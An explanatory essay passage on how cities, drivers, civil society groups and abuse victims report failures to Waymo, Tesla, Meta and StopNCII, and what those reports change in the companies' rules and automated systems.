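Hand signals worked much less well that night. Minutes after the first blockage, firefighters reported four or five Waymo cars backed up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances queuing behind them. Police and firefighters tried to wave the cars south for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

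The cars may have failed to recognise the gestures, or recognised them but classified every path through the crowd as unsafe. Holmes's scenarios could help with the first problem, and with the second if Waymo staged the crowd as well. Calling remote assistance is a poor substitute because, as San Francisco's officials pointed out in 2023, an officer directing traffic can't safely leave the junction to talk to a company about one car.

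The blockages appear not to have harmed anyone. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, Robert Luckritz, the head of the local ambulance service, said he did not believe the first blockage had affected any patient's outcome. Waymo added that its cars had been in 80% fewer injury crashes than other drivers over more than six million miles in Austin, but a crash count would not include an ambulance that had to turn round.

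### The emailed geofence

Austin already had a way to keep robotaxis away from a major emergency. In *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, city official Bray (2025) explains that the city's dispatch system automatically emails the companies, and the city expects them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour. The car on Nueces Street was about a block and a half from the bar, probably well within that distance.

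City officials and Waymo give different accounts of the response to the request. Council member Paige Ellis said about half an hour passed between the dispatchers' warning and the companies' cars being kept clear. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, said the eventual zone had a radius much smaller than 1,000 feet. Waymo said it set up initial avoidance zones as soon as it heard from the city and expanded them as the scale of the incident became clearer. Both accounts could be true if Waymo set up a small zone early and expanded it closer to the size the city expected half an hour later.

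Afterwards, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its geofence requirements for "significant events" now matched or exceeded the city's request. This useful concession changed an operating rule, so that Waymo closes a larger area to its cars when it receives an email about a major incident. The change does not require the cars to recognize gunfire, ambulances or hand signals any better than before, and Waymo has not said that it retrained a model in response to the shooting.

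An operating rule was arguably the right first remedy, because it was quick to apply and the city can check it by comparing the closed area with the one it requested. The drawback is that a customer near a shooting would have to walk out of the closed area to find a car.

But the rule depends on a prompt email. It would not help when a car meets a hose at a fire too small to count as a significant event, or an officer directing traffic at a failed light. It also cannot protect the first crews if they arrive before the zone exists. Austin's police chief said responders reached the shooting within 57 seconds, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). In these cases, the car itself has to respond correctly to what is in front of it.

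### Reports of backsliding

In spring 2026, officials from Austin and San Francisco told NHTSA that Waymo had lost some of its earlier progress. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, described "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon", according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which summarises WIRED's report of the private meeting. Officials also complained about cars freezing in emergencies. The Jalopnik article mistakenly places the Austin shooting in San Francisco, so Carroll's quoted words are more reliable than its summary.

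The available counts neither confirm nor rule out a regression. San Francisco's fire department logged about 50 written reports of interference in roughly the first seven months of 2023, when Waymo's rival Cruise was also operating there. Firefighters filed at least 31 from April 2025 to July 2026, according to *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), a post by the local advocacy group GrowSF that cites The Standard. The rate fell from about seven reports a month to about two. Waymo's cars may have improved, but Cruise has since closed its robotaxi service, and firefighters may have become less inclined to file reports. Freezing could also have become more common even as total reports fell.

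There is better evidence about 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area and that they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. It said 96% of these stops ended without anyone having to retrieve the car. But one ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late after meeting a disabled Waymo, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

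Emergency dispatchers placed 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders that day. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the longest lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March and explained that a surge in requests for remote assistance had slowed its responses. Hundreds of cars had met the same unusual conditions at once, and the company had too few people to advise them.

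Waymo told the hearing that it had adjusted its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency, so the city's complaints may have influenced both the software and the staffing. But it would not disclose how many remote staff it had per car or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. It also claimed confidentiality for the detailed stoppage data it gave the state, so San Francisco couldn't match the stoppages to fire stations, ambulance routes or bus lines.

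NHTSA sided with the cities in July. Its letter to developers (NHTSA, 2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases". The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called developers to meetings by the end of the month to present their solutions. The letter mentioned the agency's enforcement powers, but according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), it was unclear what penalty a company would face for obstructing an emergency crew.

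### What a Texas city can demand

Austin could not order Waymo to attend Holmes's session or obey the geofence emails, because Texas has barred cities from regulating driverless vehicles since 2017. Supporters of the ban argued that the industry needed it to grow, and a company might reasonably worry about facing different rules in every suburb.

The city can still enforce some ordinary traffic law. According to Bray, police can't ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, but they can file a complaint with the court, and the city can issue parking citations. Austin also collects evidence of problems with self-driving cars, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and ignored police directions. It had logged 230 problems from 2023 to early March 2026, and the total reached 248 by the end of April.

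Bray says the city uses the log to look for patterns, give the companies feedback and inform state and federal agencies. The log could help a company find situations its cars handle badly, but the entries are mostly unsuitable as training examples. People submit them without the car's sensor recordings, and nobody has independently verified them. As with the bus violations, the total also means little unless the city knows how often the cars meet a police officer or an emergency crew.

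For anything more, Austin depends on Waymo's willingness to cooperate. In an open letter on 11 March, five council members invited the company to a public meeting, according to *April 29 Special Called Joint Committee Meeting on Autonomous Vehicles* (Qadri, 2026). Waymo declined. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders*, the company says it had already answered questions from all five council offices and more than 15 city officials, and had given them a confidential account of the incident and its planned improvements. Zo Qadri, one of the five, said he had no verbal or written commitment from Waymo to adopt the measures city staff proposed.

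Private briefings can be more candid than public meetings, and Waymo did change its geofence rules. But residents can't hold the company to improvements they haven't heard about, and Qadri's remark suggests that council members were little better able to do so.

The state has more power. Since the end of May 2026, a company has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to carry passengers without a driver, and the DMV can suspend or revoke that authorisation. The company must certify that its vehicles can obey traffic law and submit a plan that, like Waymo's courses, tells emergency crews how to deal with them. Austin has asked the state to let the DMV restrict operations immediately after a serious crash and to let police issue digital tickets more quickly.

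### California's rules since July

California's cities don't license robotaxis either, but new state rules let their emergency officials order a company to clear an area, which Austin's can't do. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must also answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can limit how many cars a company runs, or where, how fast and in what weather they operate.

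Police in California can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (California DMV, 2026), effective from 1 July, requires the company to forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the DMV then reviews the incident and the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the behaviour. Koopman was unsure how much this would achieve. He told Rodriguez (*Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026) that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company and that the important thing is what happens after the notice.

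None of these provisions requires a company to train on a city's recordings or attend its demonstrations. A notice identifies a fault, and the company chooses how to fix it. That is sensible for a regulator that can't inspect the software, but it gives a fire department no say in the fix.

A fire during the December blackout shows what the two-minute rule might change. San Francisco sent the companies an avoid-the-area message at 5:32 p.m., and the first fire crew arrived at 5:36. A Waymo then blocked another crew on Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher was still on hold with the company at 5:53. Under the new rules, Waymo would have had to direct its cars out by 5:34, before any crew arrived. But the car on Grant Avenue may have already stalled and been waiting for human help, in which case an instruction to leave would not have moved it.

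The first large test of Waymo's cars after 1 July was San Francisco's 4 July fireworks, which tested how they handled crowds more than how they followed the emergency rules. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the event's only parking area, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies prove they were ready for major events, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that Waymo said several cars' batteries had died in the heavy traffic, which would also have left those cars unable to obey a geofence.

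No one appears to have published the number of noncompliance notices issued since July, or how often companies meet the 30-second and two-minute limits. Without those figures, it is too early to say that the rules have improved emergency responses. Even so, Kevin Mullin, a Bay Area congressman, has proposed similar requirements nationwide.

The firmest action since then came on 17 November 2026, when the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). In May, seven Waymos had driven between cones into closed construction lanes in the Bay Area, and the company had temporarily kept its cars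 off freeways.

The ban is another operating restriction, and it will protect road workers only while it lasts. But if Waymo wants to return to freeways, it now has a strong reason to fix how its cars behave around cones, and perhaps to accept recordings or staged scenarios from people who work on those roads. San Francisco had described the same incentive in its February filing, saying that companies collaborated most readily with local agencies when a permit decision was pending.

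After the ban, Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). One of the five was Austin, so a California agency's order led Waymo to take its cars off freeways that Austin's city council had no power to close to them.

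## Tesla owners' recordings of driving errors

Tesla's customers supply recordings just by driving, whereas cities have to persuade Waymo to accept theirs. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches the road, ready to take over. Chuck Cook, an airline pilot in Jacksonville, Florida, filmed the system's attempts at a difficult left turn near his home, and Tesla began working on that turn in 2022. His car now makes the turn well, but it is much harder to tell whether this work improved FSD at other junctions.

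### From a takeover to a retrained model

When an owner takes over from FSD, it suggests that the software made a mistake. The software also runs in the background while the owner drives manually. According to Touretzky's (2022) *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, if the driver does something the software would not have done, the car records it for possible use in training.

At that event, Tesla's engineers explained how they had fixed one error (a transcript is on GitHub). As FSD approached a turn, it classified a car ahead as stopped in traffic and slowed down for it, but the car was empty and awkwardly parked. Tesla corrected the label to "parked" and put the clip in a test set of 126 similar cases. It then requested more examples from its fleet, corrected the labels on 13,900 clips that the model had got wrong, and retrained the model on them. The retrained model classified the car correctly.

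Tesla used the original clip mainly to learn what to look for, and its fleet supplied the examples. An owner who reports an error therefore doesn't have to collect thousands of clips, provided Tesla decides the error is worth fixing.

Cars find such examples with automatic triggers. Elluswamy's *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk by the head of Tesla's AI team, describes several kinds. Engineers can specify a condition, use a small neural network to detect one type of scene, or compare the model's prediction with what happened next. Tesla has to be selective because its fleet produces far more data than the company could store.

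*Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), a recorded company presentation, describes an early case in which the model lost track of the vehicle ahead when a truck dumped snow in front of the cameras. Tesla collected similar clips from its fleet and labelled 10,000 of them within a week, mostly with software. The software had the whole recording, so it could use later frames to work out where a hidden vehicle had been. Tesla also employed more than 1,000 people to label data, after finding that an outside contractor was slow and its work was not good enough.

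Tesla has since changed what its model learns. Elluswamy says a single network now takes in camera video and outputs steering and acceleration. Labels such as "parked" can still help with training and debugging, but the model can also learn from how drivers used the wheel and pedals, so ordinary driving supplies demonstrations. He adds that rare scenes are hard to stage because every vehicle must be in the right place at the right speed. Austin's parking-lot session avoided this difficulty by leaving out traffic.

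Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part of the work. Tesla keeps a database of old failures and replays them with newer software. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes a case in which Full Self-Driving passed close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Tesla turned the clip into a simulation, in which newer software gave the pedestrian more room.

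Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2024 that testing was a bigger limit on progress than data or training. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD AI Having Exactly The Problem I Thought* (2024) quotes him describing loading candidate models into 100,000 cars and adding up the differences between what each model predicted and what the driver did. Owners therefore help Tesla choose between models as well as train them, usually without knowing it.

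### Chuck Cook's left turn

At Cook's turn, which has no traffic signal, a car has to cross three lanes of fast traffic from the left, pass through a gap in the median, and join three more lanes with traffic from the right. In April 2022, Tesla North (2022), a Tesla news site, reported that FSD crept too far into the junction and entered lanes slowly when it should have waited. Sometimes the car got stuck beside the median with its rear bumper in traffic, according to Jordan News' *What riding in a self-driving Tesla tells us about the future*, an account of a day journalists spent with Cook that August.

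Musk saw the videos that summer and promised to solve the problem. Tesla sent several test cars to the turn and spent weeks there trying new software and gathering data. Tesla North's *Drone Captures Tesla Testing FSD Beta with 'Chuck Cook' Unprotected Left Turns* (2022) says Cook recognised the cars by their Texas manufacturer plates. Tesla does not appear to have published what these cars recorded or disclosed whether it also trained on recordings from Cook's own car.

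Tesla's descriptions of the first fix suggest engineering more than imitation. In the July 2022 release notes, quoted in Torque News' *Elon Musk Praises Tesla's AI Team After Solving Chuck Cook Style Unprotected*, Tesla says it improved where the car stopped by "utilizing the median safety regions". The August notes, in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes [LIST]* (2022), describe a change that let the software accelerate as sharply as a person would when pulling out in front of fast traffic. Engineers may have used data from the turn to tune these changes, but neither description mentions training on it.

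The fix worked, at least at first. Cook called the car's performance that September "hundred-percent", according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta 10.69.2.2 vs Unprotected Left Turns* (2022). When the car had to wait in the median, it now positioned itself so that traffic could pass safely in front of and behind it.

Later versions were less consistent. Tesla Oracle's *Chuck Cook tests Tesla FSD Beta v12.3 at challenging unprotected left turns* says version 11 brought no significant improvement. For version 12, Tesla replaced about 300,000 lines of code with neural networks, according to Musk. In Cook's first test of that version, in March 2024, a pickup truck turned across the car's path and the car stopped in a traffic lane, halfway to the median. Cook had to accelerate out of danger. He disliked the car's habit of pausing in the lane "to buy time", which the 2022 changes should have discouraged.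 The old fix may have been lost with the old code, although the truck made that attempt unusually difficult.

Tesla Oracle's *Chuck Cook tests Tesla FSD v12.4.1 at his difficult unprotected left turn* (2024) reports that three months later, Cook took over about twice in nine attempts. The site's writer thought the car adapted after Cook drove the turn himself as a demonstration. That is unlikely, because Tesla trains its models on its own computers and sends them to cars in software updates. Different traffic on the next few attempts is a simpler explanation.

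By October 2025, Cook was delighted with version 14.1.2. In six or more attempts, he took over once, because of a motorcycle with its headlight off, and he wasn't sure he had needed to. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.1.2 exhibits impressive performance at unprotected left turns (video review)* (2025) quotes him calling the car's decision-making "probably perfect every time".

The samples are small and described mostly by sites for Tesla enthusiasts. A car that needed a takeover on one attempt in ten would still complete nine attempts in a row unaided about 39% of the time (0.9^9), so the results can't reliably rank one version against the next. But the change since early 2022, when the car crept into moving traffic, is large enough to believe, and anyone can watch the videos. Austin's school district had no comparable evidence after it lent Waymo its buses.

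### Did other junctions improve?

Cook was cautious about this in 2022. He knew that Tesla's engineers were concentrating on his car's behaviour and that other cars might do worse in places the company had studied less closely, Jordan News reports. His own car had trouble elsewhere in Jacksonville. It twice swerved into a motel's parking lot during the journalists' visit, and did so again on three of the six times Cook later drove past the motel.

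Tesla tried to treat the turn as one example of a wider type. Its release notes refer to "Chuck Cook style" turns, and Cook heard at the company's 2024 shareholder meeting that it had identified at least 1,000 similar ones in the United States. Training on many such turns makes a model less likely to memorize the layout of a single median. Cook's most valuable contribution may have been getting Tesla to treat his problem as a category, because the company could then find examples without him.

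However, Tesla has not published results for those 1,000 turns from before and after the work. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety studies supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports 74–84% fewer automatic emergency-braking activations with FSD than in manually driven Teslas. The studies draw on nearly two billion miles across all types of road, so this figure could improve even if performance at difficult left turns did not change.

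Elluswamy says Tesla had no data from China when it first released FSD there, yet he shows the software backing up on a narrow mountain road to let another car pass. A model that can apply its training in a new country could plausibly apply a skill learned in Jacksonville at another American junction. But Tesla chose the clips, and they don't show how often the software failed on similar roads.

Complaints to regulators give some reason, though a weak one, not to judge FSD at junctions by its performance at the most famous one. In its investigation of FSD, NHTSA counted 62 complaints and 18 media and company reports that might relate to traffic violations, including cars running red lights and turning from lanes marked for going straight. Those are different mistakes from misjudging a gap in traffic, and the count doesn't show how often they happen.

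Cook's turn is also now a poor measure of general progress, because Tesla tests its software there. In July 2024, Cook saw Tesla's test cars at the turn again, and Musk confirmed they were running version 12.5, which customers did not yet have (Tesla North (2024)). A fairer test would use similar turns that Tesla's engineers don't know are being watched.

### Priority for Musk and video makers

In July 2024, Business Insider reported that Tesla gave special attention to data from Musk and from drivers likely to post about their experiences. Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers* (2024) summarises the investigation. Business Insider interviewed more than a dozen current and former Tesla workers, all but one of whom spoke anonymously. They said annotators, who review and label clips, scrutinised recordings from Musk's cars and sometimes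 worked on a separate "VIP" queue for well-known drivers.

Several annotators said they had worked on routes around the offices of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, and around a mansion Musk used to own. One former employee said that making Musk's car perform better "felt dishonest." Electrek's account includes no response from Tesla.

The details are hard to check because the sources are anonymous, but Tesla's weeks of testing at Cook's turn are public evidence that a popular video could redirect the company's work. Some of the employees defended the practice, arguing that video makers find useful failures by pushing the system to its limits. Cook, for example, repeated the same manoeuvre in different traffic and filmed it from a drone, which gives an engineer far more to work with than an angry message about a near miss.

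But this way of choosing problems favours places where someone with an audience drives. Tesla would have to learn about an equally dangerous turn in a town with no Tesla video makers through automatic triggers or ordinary takeovers. It also makes the videos misleading as advertising. Musk has often urged people to watch them, and if the allegations are right, buyers were seeing FSD on some of its best-prepared roads. Electrek's writer, who drove mainly in Quebec and the northeastern United States, had long found the system worse than it looked online.

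### People without a Tesla

Pedestrians and cyclists appear in Tesla's recordings, but they can't choose which moments the car marks as errors. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023), written for people who may have seen one of its test cars, says that the cars gather road data. The person walking a dog at night benefited from a correction because the driver also thought the car was too close. If the driver had been comfortable, he or she would not have taken over, however frightened the pedestrian was. An automatic trigger might still catch a very close pass, but Tesla's engineers decide what counts as too close.

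The same limitation affects what the model learns from good driving. Elluswamy argues that engineers can't write down everything people want from a car, such as how early it should brake, so the model should learn it from examples. Those examples come from drivers, most of whom care about pedestrians, so a model that imitates them will usually be considerate. But it may also pick up habits that benefit drivers at other people's expense.

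InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* cites Business Insider interviews with 17 current and former annotators, who said Tesla told them to ignore some signs banning U-turns or right turns on red. The reported aim was for the car to "drive like a human". A driver in a hurry might welcome that, but cities often put up no-turn-on-red signs to protect pedestrians, who had no part in Tesla's decision.

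Openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, gives its users more control. Owners install a small device in a car they already have. By default, the device uploads driving recordings that comma.ai uses for training, but owners can turn the uploads off. The software's code is public, so an owner who dislikes a change can install an older version or one that someone else has modified. Comma.ai has also released 10,000 images from its users' cars in a project called comma10k and invited the public to help label them.

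A pedestrian with some technical skill could therefore label an image for openpilot or propose a change to its code, neither of which Tesla offers. But comma.ai trains the official driving models and chooses the recordings used to train them. Those recordings come from inside the car, so a pedestrian who has a near miss with an openpilot user still depends on the driver noticing, or the software detecting, that something went wrong.

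## Reports from civil society groups and abuse victims to social media platforms

Someone threatened in a Facebook post can report the post itself as evidence, whereas a pedestrian who has a near miss with a Tesla usually has no recording to send the company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says people report millions of pieces of content every day, and it gives selected civil society groups a separate channel. These reports get posts removed, but it is less clear whether they improve the automated systems that look for similar posts.

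### What a report can change

The platform may only delete the reported post. It may also use the reviewer's decision as a label to train a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories such as allowed and prohibited. The classifier could then find similar posts that nobody has reported. If the post exposes a gap in the rules, the company may change them. The report may also have no effect, because the reviewer disagreed with it or nobody read it.

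Meta publishes removal totals. For its selected groups, it also publishes response times and the number of items it passed to its policy staff. It does not appear to publish how many reports became training labels.

A platform can choose its own posts to label and train a classifier without any reports from the public. In a 2021 appeal, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled that Facebook had wrongly removed a Burmese-language post about China. No user had reported the post. According to The Verge, Facebook explained that it had automatically selected the post as part of a sample for classifier training and sent it to a human reviewer.

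### Meta's Trusted Partners

The selected groups belong to Meta's Trusted Partner programme, which ranges from small local organisations to international human rights bodies. In February 2023 the programme had 465 partners in 122 countries, which sent about 1,000 reports a month. Meta told partners that it used no automation to assess these reports. A team working around the clock ranked the reports by urgency and brought in native speakers or policy specialists as needed.

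Facebook had badly needed such help in Myanmar, where it once had only one Burmese speaker reviewing flagged posts, according to Media Matters. United Nations investigators later concluded that coordinated online hate campaigns were part of the background to the military's 2017 atrocities against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority.

The most detailed outside account of Meta's Trusted Partner programme is *Safety at Stake* (2023) by Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media and is a Trusted Partner. Meta agreed to review the programme with Internews, then withdrew and declined to tell other partners about the review. Internews therefore interviewed and surveyed 24 partners it already knew, about 5% of the total. They came from every major region, but frustrated partners may have been more likely to take part. Meta objected that the sample did not fairly represent the programme.

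Almost all the partners interviewed had waited more than a month for a reply to at least one report, and over a third had waited several months. Almost all had also sent reports that received only an automated acknowledgement. Internews itself waited 232 days for a reply about posts inciting violence against LGBT people, and Meta then decided that the posts broke no rules.

Partners in Ukraine fared much better, typically receiving replies within 24 to 72 hours after the Russian invasion in 2022. Partners in Ethiopia, who reported similar threats and disinformation during the Tigray war, regularly waited weeks or months. Meta said it gave priority to countries in crisis, so Ethiopia should have been among the first to get replies. Internews concluded that Meta could reply quickly wherever it chose to spend the money. The review named no other countries, to protect its participants, so it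 contains no separate result for Myanmar.

Some reports never reached Meta. Internews could register only six email addresses, and a report from any other address disappeared without an error message. Partners who knew someone at Meta often wrote to that person on WhatsApp or Signal instead, and their cases moved faster. Internews could not tell whether Meta recorded these messages as reports. If not, Meta's figures would leave out some of the most urgent cases.

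The partners' most useful contribution was often knowing what a post meant. One partner described posts that identified a person and told readers to "go kiss him", which local people understood to mean "kill him". The partner explained this to Meta, but said the company was not interested. Another partner reported posts falsely linking a man to the Islamic State group, and Meta replied that they broke no rules. Meta removed the posts only after the man was murdered and the partner sent a news article about his death.

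Meta told Internews that its policies, not its partners, determine what it removes, and that unclear reports slow its replies. But Meta also loses information when it replies slowly. Two of the partners had stopped sending reports altogether.

### Meta's own response times

Meta refused to give Internews its response times, but one emerged in an Oversight Board case from Haiti. A partner had reported a video of a crowd trying to break into a police cell and calling for a lynching. The partner reported it 11 days after it appeared, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Board recommended that Meta assess how well it was handling partners' reports, which led to Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025).

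| Trusted Partner reports | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of content reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final reply | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Pieces of content sent for policy review | over 40 | over 600 |

A median of about one day is compatible with Internews's account, because many cases can still take much longer. One partner told Internews that most of its reports received a reply within five days, while about a fifth took weeks or received no reply. In 2022, 31% of cases took more than five days. That share had fallen to 19% by 2024, but the number of such cases probably rose. If each piece of content counted as one case, the number rose from about 3,700 in the 2022 quarter to about 9,300 in the 2024 quarter.

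Meta's figures for policy review come closest to showing that it learns from reports. Meta says the content reviewed this way can lead it to update its rules, so that it handles similar reports more efficiently. But this content made up only about 1.2% of the reported content in 2024, and Meta has not disclosed how many of these items led to a change.

Meta removed more than 60,000 pieces of content in 2025 because of the programme, according to its *Human rights report* (2026). If partners kept reporting at the 2024 pace, that would be roughly three in ten of the items they sent. The rest would include requests to restore accounts and posts that Meta had wrongly taken down, so they would not all be failures.

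Partners also influence how Meta looks for content. In 2025 they warned Meta about escalating violence in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, and Meta designated the conflict a crisis under its emergency policy. It then consulted them about which false claims to remove because they were likely to cause physical harm. Between 2022 and 2024, Meta collected hashtags from partners to improve its automatic detection.

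A list of claims or hashtags is useful, but it works more like a fixed rule than like retraining. It covers only the items on it, so people can get around it by switching to a new hashtag. Meta may also have trained classifiers on its partners' examples. In a statement about Myanmar, Meta said feedback from civil society had guided its work there, including its investment in Burmese-language technology, but it did not describe any training data.

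### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta decided to rely less on automatic removals. It focused its automated systems on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and would generally wait for a report before acting on less severe ones. It also required much higher confidence before its systems removed a post, and loosened its rules on hateful conduct to allow more discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender.

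Meta's reason was that automated systems made too many mistakes. In December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals were wrong. EFF (2025), a US digital civil liberties group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and pointed to reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, and that the amount of violating content people saw had barely changed in most categories.

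The more recent *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The company counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content. If the total were 200 billion, wrongful removals could still approach 200 million. The share of removals that were wrong would be more informative.

Reports matter more under the new approach, but they have not made up for the drop in automatic removals. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) compares Facebook's global figures for the second halves of 2024 and 2025. Removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million to 2.5 million. The share that Facebook found before anyone reported it fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%.

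Those percentages imply that removals prompted by users rose from about 600,000 to between 650,000 and 850,000. Removals that Facebook initiated fell by about 10 million. Some of that fall was intentional, because the looser rules allow posts that Facebook used to delete, and some of the earlier removals were mistakes. Even so, people who had relied on the automatic system now have to find and report much more abuse themselves.

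### A hundred reports from Myanmar

Human Rights Myanmar tested how well such reports worked. Between August 2025 and July 2026, its researchers collected 232 Facebook posts they judged to be hate speech serious enough for international law to permit or require restrictions. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The researchers waited a month, and 132 posts disappeared, but they couldn't tell whether Facebook or the users who posted them had deleted them.

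They reported the remaining 100 posts through Facebook's ordinary reporting form, using accounts with no visible link to the organisation. Facebook removed three posts, rejected 89 reports and left eight undecided. The researchers appealed every rejection, and Facebook removed another 13 posts, leaving 84 of the 100 online.

These 100 posts were probably harder than average, because they had already stayed up through a month of Facebook's usual checks. The researchers also chose them by the standards of international law, so Facebook may have been right that some did not break its own rules. The test does not show how Meta would have treated the same posts if a Trusted Partner had sent them.

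Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most of the appeals exactly 156 hours after submission. Its decisions to remove posts came at irregular intervals. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may have been closing reports automatically at a deadline, but acknowledges that batch processing could also explain the pattern. If Facebook closed the reports unread, the rejections would make harmful training labels, because a classifier would learn that hate speech nobody had checked was acceptable.

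Only 1% of the posts called for imminent physical harm, while 75% contained slurs or mocked people's identity. Facebook probably treats much of the latter group as less severe abuse, which it now acts on only after someone reports it, and such reports rarely worked in this test.

Justice For Myanmar had better results with complaints about who was behind accounts. BNI's *Meta removes Myanmar military accounts following advocacy report* describes how the organization identified pages, profiles and groups linked to the military and its businesses. Meta removed 109 of them under a ban it had adopted in 2021. Tracing the links may have taken considerable work, but once Meta accepted them, it did not have to decide whether each post was hateful.

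### Trusted flaggers in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle notices from trusted flaggers first. National regulators award this status to organisations that are independent of the platforms and skilled at identifying illegal content. Trusted flaggers must publish annual reports on their notices, and a regulator can withdraw a flagger's status if too many of its notices are inaccurate.

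This arrangement fixes some of the weaknesses that Internews found. A regulator, rather than Meta, selects the groups, and priority no longer depends on knowing someone at the company. But the status covers illegal content, so it helps less with lawful posts that break a platform's own rules. The platform still decides whether to remove a reported post, and the law does not require it to use the notice for training. Meta's EU reporting includes trusted flagger reports that led it to remove or restrict content, along with its reasons for doing so.

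Ordinary users still depend on the standard reporting tools. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it unnecessarily difficult to report illegal content by adding extra steps and using confusing designs. It also objected that users could not include explanations or evidence in their appeals. Meta denied breaking the law.

### How StopNCII finds copies

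Victims of intimate-image abuse can get much more from a single example. StopNCII is a free tool developed by Meta and the British online-safety charity SWGfL for adults who fear someone will share a nude or sexual picture of them without consent. It uses a hash, a short digital fingerprint that lets software recognise copies of a file.

According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, the victim selects the picture on a phone or computer, and the software calculates the hash there. Only the hash leaves the device. StopNCII adds it to a bank shared with participating platforms, which compare it with the hashes of uploaded pictures. If one matches, the platform checks the uploaded picture against its intimate-image policy and removes it if it breaks the rules.

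One example is enough because the software only has to check whether other pictures match the one the victim supplied, not learn what abuse looks like.

StopNCII uses MD5 for videos. MD5 is a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if anyone alters the file at all. For photographs, StopNCII uses perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look similar, as Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* explains.

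A simplified perceptual hash could divide a picture into 64 squares and record a 1 for each square brighter than the picture's average and a 0 for each darker one. Saving the picture at lower quality might change two or three digits. A platform that allowed up to six differences would still recognise it. But cropping one side would move the contents of every square and change perhaps 20 digits, so the platform would not recognise the cropped picture.

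The platform could catch it by allowing 20 differences. But if the digits of unrelated pictures agreed only by chance, about one pair in 500 would have 20 or fewer differences. An ordinary holiday photograph would then match thousands of the hashes in a bank of two million. With a limit of six differences, only about one innocent photograph in 100,000 would match any of them. Real perceptual hashes are more sophisticated, but a platform that uses them must also choose how much difference to allow.

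StopNCII's *FAQ* warns that the original hash may not match a picture after someone crops it or adds a filter, or a video after someone trims it. It advises victims to hash a video and a few screenshots of it. Victims also need a copy of the image, which they may not have if someone else took it.

Other images go undetected because sites that have not joined StopNCII don't compare uploads with its bank, and the tool doesn't cover encrypted messages. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reports that Google joined, and Bluesky followed in November 2025. StopNCII accepts sexual deepfakes if the person shown has a copy, although Engadget states that it excludes AI-generated images.

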